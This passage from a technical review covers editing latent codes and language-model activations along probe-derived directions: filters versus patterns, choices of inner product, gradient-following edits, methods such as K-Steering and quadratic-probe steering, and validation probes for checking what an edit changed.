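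These methods assume that the property changes little over short distances. Adversarial training will blur a real jump, such as a change in the number of rings, if the shifts are large enough to cross it. Srinivas and colleagues found that too much robustness worsens both accuracy and gradients.

The penalty can badly distort a direction while barely reducing the accuracy. Suppose y = z₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The correct gradient is (1, 1). With λ = 0.1, the best linear probe has a gradient of about (0.91, 0.09), which is 39 degrees off, but its R² falls only from 1 to 0.984. It is therefore worth fitting probes with several penalty strengths to check whether the direction changes, even if R² hardly does.

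## Why the direction that reads a property may not be the one that changes it

A probe's gradient can be the same every time the probe is retrained and still be a poor direction for an edit. To read a property accurately, a probe often has to cancel out other things that affect the same coordinates, and the weights that do this are little evidence of where the property is stored.

### Filters and patterns

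Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained this problem with brain recordings. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal s plus the heartbeat d, and another picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The difference x₁ − x₂ equals s, so the filter, the weight vector w = (1, −1), recovers the signal exactly. Its two weights have equal magnitude, although the second sensor does not record s. If s rises by 1 and the heartbeat stays the same, the recording moves by (1, 0), which is the pattern.

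If x₁ and x₂ were latent coordinates, a step along the filter, (1, −1), would raise s by 2 but lower d by 1, while a step along the pattern would change only s. The two directions are 45 degrees apart, but if x₂ were d/10, the filter would be (1, −10), which is 84 degrees from the pattern.

One can compute the pattern from the filter and the covariance matrix of the data, Σ. If s and d are independent with variance 1, the variances of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1 and their covariance is 1, so

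Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0).

This works because Σw lists the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's output, w·x. Regressing the coordinates on that output gives

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw),

which is how far the vector moves on average when the output rises by 1. The product w·Σw is the variance of the output, so it is positive, and a step along the pattern always raises the linear probe's prediction too. For an ordinary least-squares probe, Σw equals the covariance of each coordinate with the property itself, so one can find the pattern without fitting a probe.

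Multiplying a gradient by Σ also removes its arbitrary component in directions where the codes never vary. In the earlier example of a copied coordinate, the probes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) all have the same pattern, (1, 1), and a step along it raises the decoded property.

However, the pattern also includes anything that tends to change with the property. If s and d have a correlation of 0.5, the filter is still (1, −1), but Σw is (1.5, 0.5). A step along Σw raises d by half as much as s. In the molecular model, fat solubility is correlated with simple features of the string, so a step along the solubility pattern would probably change some of those features.

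Haufe and colleagues' general formula, A = ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, can correct for this given a probe for d as well. The columns of W are the filters, and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of their outputs. With filters for both s and d, the column of A for s is again (1, 0), whatever the correlation between s and d.

### Filters and patterns in image classifiers

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared filters and patterns as concept vectors for image classifiers. Their main filter was the weight vector of a linear support vector machine, a common choice for Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors. Their pattern was the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the concept label, which for a yes-or-no concept points along the difference between the two class means.

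They planted the concepts so they would know the correct direction. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin dataset, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated images of birds whose class depended on a single body part. They then made pairs of images with and without the concept, and took the difference between the network's internal vectors for each pair as the true shift.

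The pattern had a higher average cosine similarity with the true shifts than the filter did at all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on all three datasets. The filter, however, was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

The definitions explain part of this result. If the two groups of images are otherwise alike, the difference between their means estimates the average true shift, so the pattern should align with it. The more informative finding is that classifiers trained on the same vectors learned directions that differed from this shift.

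Pahde and colleagues also fine-tuned networks to ignore the timestamp by penalising the slope of the output along the concept vector. In VGG16, the share of a relevance map that fell on the timestamp dropped from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern, but no lower than 0.54 with any of four filters. In two other networks, the share hardly changed with either method. In ResNet-18, one of these two, when every image had a timestamp, accuracy rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern and to 60% with the best filter, but the pattern also lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%.

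### An edit that fails along both directions

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) added vectors to a model's internal state and checked the result, which Pahde and colleagues did not do. They used Rayworld, a simulated world in which they could calculate the correct result of every edit. Two discs move at constant velocity in a plane, and an observer sees them through a fan of 128 rays. Each ray returns the brightness of the nearest disc it hits, or zero if it misses both. A transformer with about 25 million parameters receives only these one-dimensional frames and learns to predict the next one. A linear probe could read the discs' positions and velocities from the transformer's internal vectors with an R² of 0.87, and an MLP probe could do so with an R² of 0.97.

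Each edit was meant to move one disc to a random new position. The simulator can make the same move and render the frame that should come next. Let d_edit be the error of the model's prediction compared with that frame, and d_uned its error compared with the frame that would have followed without the edit. Both errors cover only the rays that differ between the two frames. Then

Edit Index = (d_uned − d_edit) / (d_uned + d_edit).

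The index is 1 if the prediction matches the edited world and −1 if it matches the unedited one. A second measure, Edit Fidelity, covers the whole frame. It is 0 if the prediction is no more accurate than it would be without the edit, and 1 if the prediction is perfect.

| Method | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | −0.93 | 0 |
| Smallest change that gives the linear probe the target reading | −0.10 | 0.04 |
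| 100 gradient steps using the MLP probe | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Best result in the tests of encoding directions | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Inverse map | +0.59 | 0.66 |

The encoding directions are patterns, which Brodjian and colleagues found by regressing the internal vector on the discs' positions and velocities. They tried these directions at every layer and many step sizes, applying each edit either at that layer only or again at every later layer. The −0.02 is the best result from this search, which also included repeated edits with the linear probe. The inverse map is a small MLP that takes the desired positions and velocities and outputs a complete internal vector to replace the old one.

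An index near zero means that the prediction was about equally far from both frames, not that the edit half worked. A fidelity of 0.02 means that the frame as a whole barely improved.

Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the model never forms a compact record of where the discs are, and instead gradually draws the next frame over its layers. A small example shows why a fixed direction would then fail. Suppose a disc can be in one of five equally common positions, and the code has a 1 in the matching coordinate and 0 everywhere else. The weights (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) read the position perfectly, and the pattern is

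a = (−0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2).

To move the disc from position 1 to position 4, we add 3a to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and get (0.4, −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.6). The probe now reads exactly 4, but the correct code is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and the largest entry of the edited code is at position 5. An inverse map could output the correct code.

The pattern describes a straight-line relationship between the property and the vector. A yes-or-no concept has only two class means, which always lie on a line. This may be why patterns worked better for the planted image concepts than for continuous positions, whose average vectors can follow a curve.

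Other results in the study fit this explanation. In a version of Rayworld with only five rays, edits to the continuous positions had an index of +0.14 with the linear probe and −0.10 with the MLP's gradient. When the probes predicted categories based on which rays a disc would light, the indices rose to +0.51 and +0.60. In a model trained on the board game Othello, where each square is empty or holds one player's token, both methods scored above +0.8, so probe directions can work well without correction.

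The Rayworld edits were mostly large jumps, so they do not rule out using a local pattern for small moves. All the models also had the same architecture.

### The steepest direction depends on the coordinates

Either the filter or the pattern can be the direction of steepest increase, depending on how we measure step length. Rescaling the coordinates is the simplest way to change that measure.

Suppose two latent coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An MLP probe trained on standardised coordinates, z₁/2 and z₂/0.5, has a gradient of (1, 1) at some code. A step of (1, 1) in standardised coordinates is a step of (2, 0.5) in the original ones. But the gradient in the original coordinates is (1/2, 1/0.5) = (0.5, 2), because the chain rule divides by each standard deviation where the step multiplies by it. The cosine between the two directions is

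(2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2) / 4.25 = 0.47,

which corresponds to an angle of 62 degrees.

The prediction rises along both directions. When length is measured in the original coordinates, (0.5, 2) is the steepest direction, with a rise of 2.06 per unit compared with 0.97 along (2, 0.5). When length is measured in the standardised coordinates, (2, 0.5) is the steepest, with a rise of 1.41 per unit compared with 1.06 along (0.5, 2).

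Elabid and colleagues test whether linear probes give the same predictions after the latent space is rotated. Rotations preserve every length and angle, so this test cannot detect a dependence on scale.

More generally, one can define the squared length of a step δ as δᵀMδ, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero step a positive length. Choosing M means choosing an inner product. The steepest direction is then M⁻¹∇f, which is the ordinary gradient when M is the identity. Setting M = Σ⁻¹ measures each step relative to how much the codes vary in that direction. The steepest direction is then Σ∇f, which for a linear probe is the pattern.

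Standardising each coordinate makes part of the same correction, because it uses the variances in Σ but not the correlations. In the heartbeat example, it turns the filter (1, −1) into (2, −1), which is still 27 degrees from the pattern.

### Inner products for language models

A language model's outputs do not determine which inner product is right. In the last layer, the probability of a token y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the model's internal vector and γ(y) is a fixed output vector for that token. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the transpose of A⁻¹ leaves every product λ·γ(y), and so every probability, unchanged. But it can change the angle between two γ vectors or two λ vectors, so that perpendicular ones are no longer perpendicular. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom in choosing A to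 place both kinds of vector in one shared space.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If representations that differ only by an invertible change of coordinates count as the same, then whether two concepts are perpendicular depends on the choice of inner product.

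Park and colleagues proposed a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as a word's language and its grammatical number, are perpendicular. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) and *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describe their concrete version,

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, counting every token in the vocabulary equally. This turns a direction u that measures a concept into a direction C⁻¹u for changing it. Haufe and colleagues' correction also multiplies a measuring direction by a matrix, but that matrix is the covariance of the internal vectors. The two corrections agree for every concept only if that covariance is proportional to C⁻¹.

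The concrete version depends on an assumption about the vocabulary. If u and v measure two concepts, then uᵀC⁻¹v is the covariance between the output vectors' projections onto C⁻¹u and C⁻¹v. This covariance weights all tokens equally, so a rare word fragment counts as much as "the". The concepts are perpendicular only if the projections are uncorrelated under this weighting. Real concepts may be able to vary independently without meeting this condition.

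*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines an inner product on the internal vectors, which vary with the input. It assumes that these vectors are built from elementary units, or atoms, and chooses the inner product that makes the atoms perpendicular to one another and equally long. No inner product can make more than d atoms exactly perpendicular to one another in a d-dimensional space.

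### A local pattern for an MLP probe

An MLP's gradient changes from code to code, so its pattern has to be local too. Near a code z₀, the probe is approximately f(z₀) + ∇f(z₀)·(z − z₀). Regressing the nearby codes on this approximation gives a vector proportional to

Σ_loc ∇f(z₀),

where Σ_loc is the covariance matrix of the codes near z₀.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, developed this idea into a method called PatternLocal. Their example has two independent signals with variance 1 and an independent distractor:

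x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d.

The property depends on the product s₁s₂, which equals (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The gradient of this product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂), whose third entry is usually nonzero even though x₃ contains only the distractor d. Multiplying the gradient by the data's covariance matrix gives (s₂, s₁, 0). This direction still varies with s₁ and s₂, but a step along it leaves d unchanged.

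For such a correction to find the right direction for an edit, several assumptions must hold near z₀:

- The probe is close to linear.
- The code moves in a nearly straight line as the property changes.
- Other things that affect the code are uncorrelated with the property.
- There are enough codes to estimate their covariance, which for 256 coordinates has 32,896 distinct entries.

The size of the neighbourhood matters as well. Gjølbye and colleagues define the covariance with weights that favour codes close to z₀, but the calculation in their example uses the unweighted covariance. If the codes are Gaussian, Gaussian weights of width h change the covariance from Σ to

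(Σ⁻¹ + I/h²)⁻¹.

When h is small, this matrix is nearly h²I, so multiplying the gradient by it barely changes the gradient's direction. In the heartbeat example, the uncorrected filter is 45 degrees from the true pattern. The corrected direction is 6 degrees from it for h = 3, 27 degrees for h = 1 and 43 degrees for h = 0.3. If the codes lie on a curved manifold, a very small neighbourhood instead gives roughly the tangent projection described earlier.

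The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to capture the distractor's effect on the coordinates, but narrow enough for the probe to be nearly linear. If the distractor affects the coordinates in the same way everywhere, as in the three-coordinate example, multiplying each local gradient by the covariance of all the codes avoids this conflict. For Gaussian codes, Stein's lemma implies that the average of these corrected gradients is Cov(z, f), the pattern of a linear fit to the probe.

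PatternLocal has performed well at explaining image classifiers, but this is only indirect evidence about editing latent codes. Gjølbye and colleagues hid simple shapes in noisy images and measured how well each method's heatmap matched the pixels of the shapes. PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods when the class depended on an interaction between two shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated. But simple edge detectors did as well or better when the shapes moved in spatially smoothed noise.

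*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) warned that solutions for the linear case were unlikely to transfer to nonlinear settings in general. In some tasks, only the relationships between features carry information about the class, so it may not be clear which individual features are relevant.

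## Editing by following the gradient

A local direction is a guide only to nearby codes, even when corrected with a covariance matrix. To make a larger edit, one takes a short step along the gradient, recomputes the gradient at the new code, and repeats.

### The algorithm

To raise a probe's score s from a starting code z₀, with all codes in the same coordinates as the probe's training data:

1. Choose the score. For a numerical property, use the probe's prediction. For a yes-or-no property, use the logit. For a choice between classes, use a difference between logits.
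2. Compute the gradient g = ∇s(z) at the current code z. If its length is nearly zero, stop, because the probe gives no useful direction there.
3. Move to z + ηg/‖g‖, where η is the step length. To lower the score, subtract the step instead.
4. If the new code breaks a limit on the edit, such as a maximum distance from z₀, pull it back.
5. Stop if the score has reached its target or no longer rises, or after a set number of steps. Otherwise, return to step 2.
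6. Convert the code back to its original units, decode it and measure the property.

Elabid and colleagues define the same basic traversal for molecules, without the limits in step 4. *Navigating Chemical Space with Latent Flows* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar procedure as a flow through the latent space. It also considers a version that adds random noise to every step. If the noise fades at a suitable rate, this version tends towards the predictor's best score anywhere in the latent space instead of a nearby peak, but the predictor may be badly wrong far from its training data.

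### An example with three steps

The function f = x₁x₂ has gradient (x₂, x₁). The table compares two ways of moving from (1, −0.5) in steps of length 0.5, either recomputing the gradient before each step or keeping the first direction throughout.

| Steps taken | Code, recomputed direction | f | Code, first direction kept | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, −0.50) | −0.50 | (1.00, −0.50) | −0.50 |
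| 1 | (0.78, −0.05) | −0.04 | (0.78, −0.05) | −0.04 |
| 2 | (0.74, 0.45) | 0.33 | (0.55, 0.39) | 0.22 |
| 3 | (1.00, 0.87) | 0.87 | (0.33, 0.84) | 0.28 |

At the start x₂ is negative, so lowering x₁ raises the product. After two steps x₂ is positive, and lowering x₁ reduces the product. Edits that follow the recomputed gradient therefore start to raise x₁, while edits along the fixed direction keep lowering it.

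From (−1, 0.5), the same procedure moves the opposite way at every step and ends at about (−1.00, −0.87), again with f = 0.87. The two edits average to zero. Adding the first edit's total displacement to (−1, 0.5) would lower f to −1.87.

Following the gradient does not find the best edit, because each step depends only on the local slope. A single straight move of length 1.5 from (1, −0.5) to (1.67, 0.84) gives f = 1.41. The path therefore doesn't have to curve, although the best straight move still depends on the starting code. A curved path can do better than a straight move in the initial gradient direction but worse than a straight move in another direction.

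### Step length and target scores

Dividing the gradient by its length prevents very large moves where the probe is steep. The right step length depends on the scale of the codes. In 256 standardised coordinates, a typical code is about √256 = 16 from the mean, so a step of 0.5 is about 3% of that distance.

Steps of constant length overshoot a peak. With f = 1 − z₁² and η = 0.5, an edit that starts at z₁ = 0.2 alternates between −0.3 and 0.2 indefinitely. Halving η whenever a step fails to raise the score avoids this.

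If the aim is a target score τ, the gradient gives an estimate of how far to go. A short move of length t along the gradient raises the score by about t‖∇s‖, so the distance to the target is roughly

t ≈ (τ − s(z)) / ‖∇s(z)‖.

This estimate is exact for a linear probe, and for a ReLU probe if the move stays within one linear region. Otherwise it can be inaccurate. From (1, −0.5), the estimated distance to x₁x₂ = 0.5 is 0.89, but moving that far along the gradient raises the product only to 0.18. Where the gradient is nearly zero, the estimate becomes very large, so it needs a cap.

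Splitting the move into several steps makes it more accurate. *Activation Flow* (2026) does this to find a shift in a language model's internal vectors that produces chosen output logits. In its simpler scheme, each step is calculated to produce the next planned increase, so errors build up. In its corrected scheme, each step is calculated to reach the next planned value, which also makes up for earlier shortfalls. Applied to x₁x₂ with planned values of 0 and then 0.5, both schemes reach −0.08 after the first step. After the second, the simpler scheme reaches 0.37 and the corrected one reaches 0.44.

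### Keeping the code near the data

A probe can give a very high score to a code unlike any in its training data, so an edit needs limits. The simplest is a maximum displacement r from the starting code z₀. If z is further than r from z₀, one moves it back along the line between them until the distance is r. Displacement can be shorter than path length, as in the example above, where the path was 1.5 long but ended 1.37 from its start.

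Another way to limit an edit is to stop as soon as the property has changed. In *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) edited faces from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of model that turns latent codes into images. They stopped once an image classifier's label for the target attribute changed, because going further could alter something else. For example, applying the edit that removes glasses to someone who wasn't wearing any generally made the person look younger.

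Methods for editing language models' internal vectors commonly constrain the vector's length. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes rescaling each edited vector to its original length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) instead moves the vector along arcs on a sphere, recomputing the direction before each arc. It sets the total arc length in advance, so using more steps makes the path smoother without making it longer. Both methods prevent unusual lengths, but the edited vector can still point in a direction that never occurs in the data.

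A more direct approach is to add terms to the gradient. Shi, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Compositional Visual Generation with Latent Classifier Guidance*, combine the classifier's gradient with the gradient of the codes' log density, log p(z), and a pull towards the original code. Up to constant factors, the direction is

∇log p(z) + α∇log p(y|z) − γ(z − z₀),

where y is the wanted attribute and α and γ set the strengths of the last two terms. If one ignores the density term and treats log p(y|z) as linear with gradient w, the direction is zero at z = z₀ + (α/γ)w. The edit is then ordinary addition of a fixed vector.

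Raising the density does not necessarily keep a code near typical data. A standard Gaussian in 256 dimensions is densest at the origin, yet almost all its codes lie about 16 from there. If p(z) is this Gaussian and γ = 1, the formula gives z = (z₀ + αw)/2, which halves the original code. Shi and colleagues use a diffusion model for the density term. The model generates codes by gradually removing noise rather than climbing to the densest point.

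### Order and reversal

A straight edit adds the same vector to every code, so the order of two such edits does not matter, and subtracting the vector undoes the edit. Neither property generally holds for edits that follow a gradient.

For example, suppose one edit takes a step of length 0.5 up the gradient of x₁x₂, and another subtracts 2 from x₁. Starting from (1, −0.5), taking the gradient step first leads to (−1.22, −0.05). Subtracting first leads to (−1.22, −0.95), because x₁ is then negative, so the gradient step lowers x₂ instead of raising it.

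Aoshima and Matsubara call edits commutative if their order doesn't affect the result. For example, adding a smile and then sunglasses should give the same face as adding them in the reverse order. Their method learns an invertible map from the latent space to a second space, adds a fixed vector there for each attribute, and maps the result back. The edits follow curved paths in the original space but always commute, because vectors can be added in any order.

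Reversing an edit can also fail. After the three steps from (1, −0.5) to (1.00, 0.87), three steps down the recomputed gradient end at (0.25, −0.39). Each backward step starts from a different point than the matching forward step did, so it uses a different gradient. Smaller steps reduce this error if the probe is smooth, but with a ReLU probe the error can persist however small the steps are. With s = z₂ − 2|z₁|, for instance, codes on both sides of the line z₁ = 0 move towards it and then travel along it. Once two paths have merged, moving down the gradient cannot recover both starting points, so the only safe way to undo an edit is to keep the original code.

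*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes edits easier to reverse by steering text-to-image models along a single learned curve, γ. An encoder e estimates where an internal vector x lies along the curve, and the edit adds

γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)),

where α is the distance to move along the curve. If the curve is a straight line, this is a fixed steering vector. Moving back by α undoes the edit exactly, provided the encoder places the edited vector at e(x) + α.

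### K-Steering

Oozeer and colleagues call their method for steering language models with an MLP probe K-Steering. Its loss, L, is the mean logit of the unwanted classes minus that of the wanted ones, and each step changes an internal vector a to

a′ = a − α∇L(a).

The constant α sets the strength of the edit. When the edit is repeated, α shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. The gradient is not normalized, so edits are larger where the probe is steeper. The loss is averaged over all positions in the text, so for the same α, doubling the number of positions halves the edit at each one.

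They tested K-Steering on Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, using two datasets they compiled with GPT-4o-mini. ToneBank covers six conversational tones, and DebateMix covers ten debating styles. For comparison, they computed a contrast vector for each tone or style. This is the mean difference between the internal vectors for answers in that style and those for answers in the others. To steer towards several styles at once, they averaged the contrast vectors for those styles.

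For each method, they searched for the greatest edit strength at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the text coherent. A separate classifier at the model's last layer then measured how much the edit raised the probability of the target classes. The table gives the average increase.

| Wanted classes | Method | ToneBank, OLMo | ToneBank, Llama | ToneBank, Mistral | DebateMix, OLMo | DebateMix, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
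| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | Contrast vector | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Averaged contrast vectors | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3 | Averaged contrast vectors | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

K-Steering beat contrast vectors in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was pairs of tones on Mistral, although the paper's text reports that K-Steering did better on every model. With three wanted classes, both methods had little effect.

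Oozeer and colleagues also asked a language model to judge the generated text. For each of the 15 comparisons, they chose the combination of classes on which the two methods' classifier scores differed most. The judge agreed with the classifier about which method was better in 10 of the 15 comparisons, but in only two of the five comparisons with three wanted classes. A judge guessing at random would agree in at least 10 of 15 about 15% of the time. Since these were the cases with the largest differences, the results only weakly support the classifier's scores.

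The main results come from a single step at a single layer, so they are evidence for adapting the direction to the starting vector, but not for following a curved path. This evidence is indirect because K-Steering also trains on all the classes together, while the contrast vectors treat each class separately.

The effect of repeated steps depended on α. In one test on Llama, Oozeer and colleagues steered towards arguments based on evidence and away from straw-man arguments. When α was at most 1, the score generally improved as they added steps, up to the maximum of 10. The best scores came from two steps with α at 2.6 or 3.0. When α was above 3, repeated steps quickly made the text incoherent and the score fell to zero.

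Over six pairs of debating styles, the best scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.80 with repeated steps at one layer, and from 0.59 to 0.81 with single steps at every layer. Contrast vectors applied at every layer did about as well, beating K-Steering on two pairs, losing on two and tying on two. These tests do not show that recomputing the direction was worth the extra computation, although many small steps worked well for the Othello model.

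### Steering with a quadratic probe

Zhu and Khalili reduce the running cost with their quadratic probe, whose gradient is 2Qz + w for a fixed matrix Q and vector w. One raw gradient step gives

z′ = z + α(2Qz + w) = (I + 2αQ)z + αw.

This is an affine map, meaning a matrix times z plus a constant vector. If a linear layer of the network computes z = Ah + c from an earlier vector h, replacing A with (I + 2αQ)A and c with (I + 2αQ)c + αw builds the edit into that layer, so the edited network needs no extra computation.

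Several raw steps combine into one affine map, so one could build them in too. Scaling each gradient to length one would prevent this, because dividing by a length that depends on z is not affine. The method also doesn't fit every part of a language model. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, partly bypasses the layers' weights, so editing it directly generally requires an extra calculation for every token.

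Repeating raw steps can move a code very far. For example, with the quadratic probe x₁x₂ and α = 0.5, each step multiplies x₁ + x₂ by 1.5 and halves x₁ − x₂, so after 10 steps the sum is about 58 times as large.

Zhu and Khalili tested a single step on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored each method by multiplying the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, so that evasive answers would not score well. On Llama-2-7B, editing with the quadratic probe scored 20.4%, compared with 18.8% for the difference between class means and 13.3% for a linear probe. On Gemma-3-12B, the scores were 20.7%, 16.4% and 16.0%, in the same order. But the quadratic edit gave Llama a higher prediction loss on ordinary text than the other two methods.

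To find out where the gain came from, they kept the trained quadratic probe but replaced its gradients with their average over the training data. The score on Llama fell from 20.4% to 13.5%, almost the same as the linear probe's. They conclude that the quadratic probe's advantage comes from adapting the direction to each vector rather than from finding a better fixed direction.

This is a cleaner test than the comparison with contrast vectors in K-Steering, because the probe stays the same. But averaging the gradients removes variation in both their length and their direction. Hsu and colleagues found that varying the strength of a fixed direction can greatly improve steering, so some of the gain may have come from varying the strength alone. Testing a fixed direction with variable strength would separate the two effects.

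The benefit also varied between concepts. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the quadratic probe reduced the model's preference for the sycophantic answer by up to 0.078, compared with 0.036 for the linear probe and 0.040 for averaged contrast vectors. In the other direction, the quadratic probe raised the preference by about 0.03 and the other two methods raised it by less than 0.01. For corrigibility, the methods differed little. The quadratic probe raised the preference for corrigible answers by 0.38 or 0.41, depending on how it was fitted, while the linear probe raised it by 0.37 and contrast vectors by 0.39.

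### Earlier evidence from image generators

Researchers had already compared straight and curved edits in image generators. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*, noted that a straight edit is a flow with the same direction everywhere. They replaced this fixed direction with a small neural network that computes a direction from the current code. They trained the network on the generated images to change one attribute while keeping the others the same, so unlike a probe, it could learn how the generator responds to edits.

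They also trained a straight edit with the same objective and made both kinds of path equally long. Human assessors judged which edit changed the attribute better, and favoured the curved edits over the straight ones by 10 percentage points for faces and 48 for outdoor scenes. For faces, the curved edits led by 34 points over InterFaceGAN, an older method that moves codes perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary. Much of that larger lead probably came from the training objective rather than the curve.

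The advantage also depended on the attribute. Wavy or grey hair seemed to need a curved path, while InterFaceGAN's straight edits worked about as well for smiles and bushy eyebrows. Khrulkov and colleagues suggest that straight edits struggle with changes that affect the whole image. For example, when the goal was to add lush vegetation to a landscape, straight edits tended to make the picture greener without adding trees or grass.

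Chen and colleagues followed the gradients of small neural classifiers, trained on only 30 examples per class, and recomputed the direction after each step. With one classifier, they could shift a car's colour towards any of several others, whatever the original, while a linear method would need a direction for each pair of colours.

They also compared their method with InterFaceGAN, which makes linear edits, on 3,000 faces near the classifiers' decision boundaries. An edit succeeded if it changed the target attribute and left the other three alone. Their method succeeded more often than InterFaceGAN for gender (69% vs. 59%), smiles (93% vs. 90%), glasses (66% vs. 59%) and age (61% vs. 56%). But it also set to zero the coordinates that most affected the other attributes, so the curved path may not explain the whole improvement.

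Shi and colleagues found that straight edits were often competitive with curved ones. Both versions of their method used linear classifiers, so only the density term made the path curve. The straight version gave more realistic results when they generated new images with several attributes. When they edited several attributes in turn, the curved version's images were more realistic, but the faces looked less like the originals.

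They explain this difference with a three-dimensional Gaussian. A straight line from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, 1, 1) passes through the dense centre, but a path that changes one coordinate at a time stays at least √2 away from it. Edits made one at a time are therefore more likely to pass through regions with few real codes, where the density term helps most.

The benefit of curved steering also depends on the shape of the data. Raval and colleagues tested their curved steering method on artificial data, with two classes on separate patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. The more sharply the surface curved, the greater the method's advantage over straight steering. On the most sharply curved surfaces, it strayed about a third as far from the data as straight steering did.

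## Checking what an edit changed

An edit that follows a probe's gradient will almost always raise that probe's score, because the algorithm chooses each step to raise it. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the property has changed. Adversarial attacks fool image classifiers the same way, with small changes along the gradient that flip the predicted label while the picture looks the same to a person.

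Such attacks work partly because small shifts add up across many coordinates. Suppose a linear probe reads 256 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, using weights of 1/16 or −1/16. Its output also has variance 1. Moving every coordinate by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by 256 × 0.1/16 = 1.6 standard deviations.

Some gradient edits come directly from adversarial attacks. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) uses two standard image-classifier attacks on MLP probes of the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The same calculation can produce a real edit or an adversarial example, and the probe's score doesn't show which.

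Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2023) give an example of the second outcome in *Wasserstein Loss for Semantic Editing in the Latent Space of GANs*. They tested an existing method that learns small shifts in an image generator's latent space, guided by a classifier of the latent codes, to add a digit to pictures of one, two or three handwritten digits. When the latent classifier classified every edit as successful, a separate image classifier found the extra digit in only 32% of the pictures that started with one digit, 31% of those with two and 64% of those with three.

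The penalty on large shifts had made the problem worse, because searching for the smallest change that flips a classifier is how one finds adversarial examples. But without the penalty, edits to faces left the region of real codes and looked unrealistic. Doubinsky and colleagues' own method moves codes without the attribute towards the distribution of codes that have it. It added the digit in 90% to 99% of pictures.

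### Four tests of increasing strength

| Test | What a pass adds | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A validation probe, trained on separate data, also detects the change | The change is not peculiar to the editing probe | Both probes may make the same mistake |
| Validation probes for other properties stay the same | The edit is fairly specific | Untested properties may have changed |
| An outside tool finds the change in the decoded output | The edit affects what the decoder produces | The output may be unrealistic |
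| The network's later behaviour matches a known correct result | The rest of the network responds as intended | The edit may fail in other situations |

A low score from a validation probe does not always mean that the edit exploited the first probe. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) re-examines an experiment in which Renz and colleagues searched for molecules that a classifier would rate as active drugs. Two control classifiers gave those molecules much lower scores. One had been trained on the same data with a different random seed, and the other on separate data. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search had exploited quirks of the first classifier.

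However, Langevin and colleagues found a similar gap in held-out molecules that no search had optimised. In one dataset, the molecules that the first classifier scored highest got between 0.5 and 0.6 from it, but less than 0.2 from the classifier trained on separate data. Some gap is expected, because picking the highest scores favours molecules that the first classifier overrates. When Langevin and colleagues used data and settings for which the classifiers agreed on unoptimised molecules, the gap after optimisation mostly disappeared.

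It is therefore best to compare the two probes on unedited codes first. One can then judge an edited code's validation score against the validation scores of unedited codes that have the same editing-probe score.

### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) use validation probes to measure an edit's completeness (how fully it changes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes other properties).

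Suppose an edit is meant to switch a property to a new value. Let P̂ be the validation probe's probabilities after the edit, and let P* be the goal, which gives the new value a probability of 1. Then

completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*),

where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Because P* puts all its probability on one value, completeness is simply the validation probe's probability for that value.

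For a property that should stay the same, let P be the probabilities before the edit and Q those after it. Then

selectivity = 1 − δ(Q, P)/m,

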